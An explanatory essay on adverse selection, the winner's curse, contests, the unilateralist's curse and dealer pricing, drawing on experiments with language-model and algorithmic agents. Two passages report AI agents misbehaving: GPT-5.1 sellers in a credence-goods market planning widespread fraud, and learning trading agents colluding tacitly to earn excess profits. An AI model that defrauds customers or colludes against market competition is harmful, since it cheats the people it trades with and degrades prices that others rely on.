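A patient or car owner often can't tell which treatment or repair they need, or whether they received it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving it was worth 10 to them. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

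In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually provided, so their prices revealed their incentives. Sellers with no stated objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earned 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so customers should have expected the cheap treatment every time. Every customer still bought, even though the cheap treatment would solve the problem only half the time and would leave them with 1 on average, less than if they hadn't bought.

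When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own payoff, average prices were 5 and 9. At those prices, the seller made 3 on either treatment and had no financial reason to cheat, but no customer bought. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers responded to price levels and ignored the incentives behind them. Staying away was probably right here, because these sellers still planned widespread fraud.

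Repeated experience didn't reliably help. In 16-round markets where sellers could charge for a treatment they hadn't provided, four customers facing profit-maximising sellers whom they could identify earned a total of $55, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying away. They kept returning once prices were low enough.

Of the four studies of language models, this one comes closest to adverse selection, because a low price can signal bad service. But the customer has to predict what the seller will do after the sale, whereas the buyer in the company-purchase game has to infer something the seller knew before accepting. A model that fails to make the prediction is more likely to fail to make the inference, but it won't necessarily do so.

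### Whether disclosure helps

If the owner in the company-purchase game had to disclose V, the buyer could offer slightly more than V and both would gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found that disclosure doesn't always help when each side already knows its own value for the item. They tested ten recent models with three levels of information about the other side's values and costs. The models traded several goods, bargained over one, or took part in a market with three buyers and three sellers.

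In the six-agent market, each agent submitted one price. The table compares markets where agents were told only how the participants ranked by value or cost with markets where they were told the exact figures.

| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |

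With exact figures, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed. When two agents traded two kinds of goods, exact figures reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98% to 91% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, so exact figures helped nearly every model.

These experiments test how models use information they are given, not whether they can infer it from an acceptance. They also show why negotiated prices are hard to interpret: a model that offers less after learning more may be bargaining harder while its estimate of the item's value stays the same.

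### Testing the inference itself

A language model can play the company-purchase game from a short prompt, but an offer of zero would be weak evidence that it had reasoned its way there. The puzzle appears in textbooks and many papers, so the model might remember the answer. Small changes to the rules would make the remembered answer wrong.

| Version | Best offer | Offer by a buyer that ignores what acceptance implies |
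|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 37.5 |
| V runs from 20 to 120 | 40 | 62.5 |
| The company is worth 2.5V to the buyer | 100 | 62.5 |
| The owner's lowest acceptable price is a random number from 0 to 100, unrelated to V | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In the third version, a buyer offers too little if it ignores what acceptance implies, so a model that had only learned to be cautious would do badly. In the last version, acceptance reveals nothing about the company, and the buyer should use its original estimate of 75.

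## Contests and trading markets

A bidder that loses an auction usually pays nothing, but a company that loses a research race has still paid for its research. Similarly, an AI agent that attempts a task for a client who pays only for the best result uses computing time or effort even if it loses. Economists model such contests as all-pay auctions, in which the highest bid wins but every bidder pays its own bid. The bid may be money, computing time or effort.

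### How sunk effort changes the bid

Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found the equilibrium for Milgrom and Weber's general model, which includes common values. A contestant with signal x bids

b(x) = ∫ v(t, t) · f(t | t) dt

where the integral adds up all signals t from the lowest to x. Here v(t, t) is the prize's expected value if the contestant's own signal and the best rival signal are both t, and f(t | t) is the probability density of that best rival signal. Each small increase in the bid beats a few more rivals, and the contestant pays for it exactly what those extra wins are worth. A contestant with the lowest possible signal bids nothing, even if the prize is certain to be valuable, because it is certain to lose.

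The formula is easy to apply to the contests in *Valuation structure in incomplete information contests* (Aycinena, Baltaduonis and Rentschler, 2018). Four contestants each receive an independent signal between 0 and 50, and the prize is worth the average of the four signals plus an amount everybody knows. The table shows the results when that amount is 25.

| Signal | Estimate from own signal | Estimate after winning | First-price bid | Chance of winning | All-pay bid |
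|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 12.5% | 4.9 |
| 40 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 51.2% | 24.3 |
| 50 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 100% | 53.1 |

The selection discount is the same in first-price and all-pay auctions, because winning reveals the same information about the prize in both. The discount is 9.4 for a signal of 25 and zero for a signal of 50, since a contestant at the top of the range already knew that its rivals' signals were lower. The bids differ, however, because the all-pay bid is the first-price bid multiplied by the chance of winning. A contestant with a signal of 25 bids only 4.9 in an all-pay auction, because it will lose seven times out of eight.

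### When good news discourages effort

This scaling works because the signals are independent. In most of the auctions described so far, signals cluster around the true value, so an agent with a good signal should expect its rivals to have good signals too. This tougher competition makes the agent less likely to win, and in a contest it also makes the agent more likely to pay and get nothing.

Krishna and Morgan's formula fails if the signals are too closely related. In an example they cite, two contestants' signals either both fall between 0 and 1 or both fall between 1 and 2. A contestant with a signal of 0.99 is almost sure to have the higher one and bids a lot. A contestant with a signal of 1.01 has better news about the prize but is almost sure to lose, so it bids almost nothing.

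Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, worked out what happens when each contestant's signal is simply good or bad. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100, and each contestant has a private forecast that is right three times out of four. Their results imply these average profits for a contestant with a good forecast:

| Contestants | First-price auction | All-pay auction |
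|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0 |

A contestant with a bad forecast makes no profit in any of these cases. With three contestants in the all-pay auction, a contestant with a good forecast makes no profit either, and it too will sometimes bid close to zero. Chi and colleagues prove that this always happens when the prize has a common value and there are enough contestants.

If entering such a contest costs anything, some contestants should stay out, including some with favorable information. People seem reluctant to stay out. Aycinena and Rentschler found far more entry than theory predicts in laboratory contests with private values (*Entry in contests with incomplete information*).

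### What people spend in contests

Aycinena and colleagues had students play 40 rounds of their common-value contest. The students spent 18.1 on average, compared with 11.9 in equilibrium. In 58% of contests, the winner spent more than the prize's expected value given that they had won. When the prize had a private value, this happened in only 12% of contests. The mistake became less common with practice but didn't disappear.

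The winner's curse, in which contestants neglect what winning implies, would explain little of the overspending. Even if all four contestants were fully cursed, average spending would rise only from 11.9 to about 12.8. Subjects also overspent when they knew exactly what the prize was worth to them, by 7.3 on average, and lost just as much money. The larger share of bad wins when the prize had a common value is better evidence of the curse, though part of that difference arises because a common value lowers the most a winner can sensibly spend and makes that limit harder to work out. Aycinena and colleagues suspect that contestants ignored what winning implied, but note that their experiment can't settle this.

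Overspending is just as common when contestants know the prize's value. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. In equilibrium, each of n contestants spends V(n − 1)/n² on a prize of known value V. People spent significantly more than this in 28 of the studies, and the median excess was 72%.

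One experiment that Sheremeta cites compared groups of different sizes. Its results imply the following spending for a prize of 100:

| Contestants | Equilibrium spending | Excess | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 30% | 32.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 61% | 30.2 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 230% | 32.6 |

People spent about a third of the prize regardless of how many rivals they had, so their losses grew with the number of rivals. In a common-value auction, this pattern would look like a sign of the winner's curse, but the curse doesn't explain it here because everyone knew what the prize was worth.

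Sheremeta attributes some of the overspending to random mistakes. In one four-person contest with equilibrium spending of 22.5, subjects who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Some people also like to win, and in another experiment more than 40% of subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero. An AI agent with neither tendency might still overspend if it misjudged its chance of winning.

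### The unilateralist's curse

The most optimistic agent in an auction or a contest mainly harms itself, but in some other situations its decision can affect everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world and their estimates of the value of going ahead are right on average, the country with the highest estimate determines the outcome.

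Suppose an initiative would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking that the initiative is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − 0.841ⁿ

This comes to 49.9% for four agents, 57.8% for five and 96.8% for twenty. If any agent can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic agent decides and the error is in the opposite direction.

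A bidder can respond to the winner's curse by bidding less, but an agent that can only act or refrain has to require a higher estimate before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when initiatives have an average value of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and all agents follow the same rule. The threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four agents launches the harmful initiative falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. If an initiative's true value were +1, at least one of them would still launch it 94% of the time.

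The threshold serves as a selection discount, because an agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives the example of fifteen researchers who each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each has a private impression, right 75% of the time, of whether publication would do good or harm. Good and harm are equally likely, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the other fourteen follow their impressions and none of them publishes, they must all think the paper is harmful. One favourable impression can't outweigh fourteen unfavourable ones, so the fifteenth researcher shouldn't publish either.

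But if everyone reasoned this way and always stayed silent, nobody could infer anything from the others' silence, and a researcher could again trust a favourable impression. In the equilibrium between these extremes, a researcher with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. The table compares this with two other rules.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of withholding a useful paper |
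|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 98.7% | almost 0% |
| Each allows for what the others' silence implies | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Correct reasoning by separate agents therefore helps much less than pooling what they know.

### Whether to defer to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. Agents can share their information and reasons, they can adjust their own estimates as above, or they can keep their opinions but let the group decide. Letting the group decide could mean obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Biologists took a collective approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

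Deferring to the group would also have stopped some people who turned out to be right. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that societies already punish dissent heavily, and that another rule in favour of conformity would slow progress. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, but reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference.

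Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a better guide to when deference matters. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials will test for them. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who are too optimistic about their own chances. Caution matters most where no later check exists, as with new technologies and rare disasters. Data on rare disasters are scarce, so estimates depend heavily on the model behind them, and agents with different models are likely to reach very different conclusions.

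Voting works well in the table because the researchers' errors are independent. If fifteen AI agents ran the same model on the same data, they would all make the same judgement. A harmful paper would then have a 25% chance of publication with or without a vote.

### Why new information alone shouldn't cause trade

In a financial market, every buyer needs a seller who thinks the price is good enough. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions, private information can't make both sides want to trade. The main premises are:

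- Traders have already made every exchange that benefits them all, so nobody still needs cash or insurance.
- They don't enjoy risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how any new information relates to the asset's value.
- It is common knowledge that both sides are willing to trade.

In the earlier example, an asset pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and each trader has privately seen one toss. An owner who saw tails values the asset at 33.3, and a buyer who saw heads values it at 66.7, so a price of 50 looks attractive to both. But each trader's willingness to trade at 50 reveals which toss they saw. Both then value the asset at 50, so neither gains by trading, and any fee would stop the trade.

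The general argument resembles Aumann's proof. Suppose both traders are indifferent to risk and start from the same probabilities. If it is common knowledge that the buyer expects the asset to be worth more than the price, the asset's average value across all remaining possibilities must be above the price. If it is also common knowledge that the seller expects it to be worth less, the same average must be below the price, which is a contradiction.

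When traders have different models, the third premise fails. New information can then lead them to trade, but only if they disagree about what it means, because they would already have bet on their different opinions of the asset's value before it arrived. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) identifies which differences in beliefs allow trade.

Suppose everybody thinks an asset is equally likely to pay 100 or nothing. Tomorrow a report on it will be good or bad, also with equal odds. Some traders believe a good report means a 90% chance of payment and a bad one means 10%. Others think the report is uninformative. Today, both groups value the asset at 50. After a good report, the believers will pay the sceptics up to 90 for it, and neither side will learn anything from the other's willingness to trade.

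This kind of disagreement can also push up today's price. Today's owner can expect to sell for 90 after a good report, or for 50 to the sceptics after a bad one, an average of 70. If buyers compete and nobody can bet against the asset, it will sell for 70 today, although no trader would pay more than 50 to keep it. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) described this effect. A buyer at 70 is betting that others will misread the report, so a discount for its own estimation error would not cover the main risk.

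### Setting a price when each trade is news

The first premise also often fails, because people sell shares to buy a house or pay a bill. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* how a dealer can trade with such people while also facing traders who know more than the dealer does.

Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal odds. One trader in five knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 100, the next trader will buy with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth nothing, the probability is only 0.4. By Bayes' rule, after a purchase the asset's expected value is

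100 × (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60

A dealer in a competitive market therefore asks 60 when selling and, by the same reasoning, bids 40 when buying. Out of every five traders who buy at 60, one is informed and costs the dealer 40, while the dealer earns an average of 10 from each of the other four, so it breaks even. If the dealer offered to buy and sell at 50, it would lose an average of 10 on every trade.

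The gap of 10 on each side corresponds to the bidder's selection discount, because both the dealer and the bidder have to decide in advance what the asset would be worth if the deal went through. The dealer adjusts upwards when it sells and downwards when it buys, whereas the bidder only adjusts downwards for a common value. The size of the dealer's adjustment depends on the share of informed traders, not the number of rivals. With half of them informed, the dealer would ask 75 and bid 25. With all of them informed, it would ask 100 and bid 0, and nobody would have anything to gain from trading with it.

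The dealer also carries its new estimate into the next trade. After one purchase at 60, it asks 69.2 and bids 50. After three consecutive purchases, its estimate is 77. But if the three buyers were copies of the same AI agent acting on the same data, the second and third purchases would add no information, and the estimate should stay at 60.

A dealer that faces traders with a different model has to judge how good that model is. If the dealer thinks the model used by the one trader in five has a 30% chance of being right and otherwise does no better than a coin toss, it should ask 53 and bid 47. If the dealer is certain that the model is worthless, it can buy and sell at 50, which will be expensive if it is wrong.

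### Whether AI agents learn from the other side of a trade

Trading algorithms can learn to account for better-informed customers when they set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2022) had Q-learning dealers set prices for customers who knew more about an asset than they did. The dealers learned to protect themselves against adverse selection and to change their prices after each trade, as theory predicts. They also charged more than the competitive price, but the gap was smaller when there were more dealers. Like the bidders trained on profit, the dealers could learn to protect themselves without reasoning about what a customer knew.

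The evidence on language models is less direct. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a trading experiment that often produces price bubbles among people. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value, both when all the traders used one model and when different models competed. But the traders could work out that value from the rules, so they had nothing to learn about it from another trader's willingness to sell. The result is therefore evidence that the models can value an asset well, but not that they can learn from other traders' offers.

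A language model's instructions can affect its trades as much as its judgement does. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) assigned models roles such as value investor or market maker, and they kept to the strategies described in their prompts. A model that ignores what a trade implies may simply be following its instructions.

The asset that pays on a coin toss would make a simple test. An experimenter could show a model one toss that lands heads, ask it to estimate the asset's value, and then tell it that an owner will sell at 50. The estimate should fall from 66.7 to 50 if the owner has seen a separate toss, but stay at 66.7 if the owner saw the same toss or must sell to pay a bill.

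The same problem arises in prediction markets, where a contract pays 100 if an event happens. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no advantage. Suppose it gives every event a 50% chance, and half of them happen. Market prices reflect better information, and are correctly set at 30 for some contracts and 70 for the rest. The agent buys at 30 and sells at 70, expecting to make 20 on each trade. It only breaks even before fees, because its estimate is off by 20 percentage points on every contract it trades.

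*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that many language models forecast real events with fairly small calibration errors, and some of their forecasts implied promising returns. But as events approached their outcome, the models' forecasts reflected new information more slowly than market prices did. A large gap between a model's forecast and the market price shortly before the outcome is therefore more likely to come from an outdated forecast than from a bargain.

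### Forecasting skill, luck and market power

Profits are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 language models manage portfolios of US stocks and prediction-market contracts for 50 days at live prices. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, did not reliably trade better.

With 21 models, the best result probably owes something to chance. Suppose none of them had any skill, and each portfolio's return varied independently with a standard deviation of 1% a day. After 50 days, the leader would on average be about 13 percentage points ahead of the group's mean return. An investor who then chose the leader for its record would overestimate its future returns, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. A model with a real advantage of 0.05% a day would need about 1,600 trading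 days, or more than six years, before its average return was two standard errors above zero.

Scoring every forecast against the outcome and the market price gives an answer sooner than waiting for profits, because it also uses events on which the agent didn't trade. The comparison should use the price when the forecast was made, because a later price may reflect news the agent couldn't have known.

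Even steady profits may come from something other than good forecasts. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which informed traders learned from their profits by trial and error. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the traders learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew. As a result, they earned more than they should have under competition, and prices became less informative. An agent that judged its forecasts by these profits would overrate its forecasts, and an outsider that relied on the prices would learn less than it expected.
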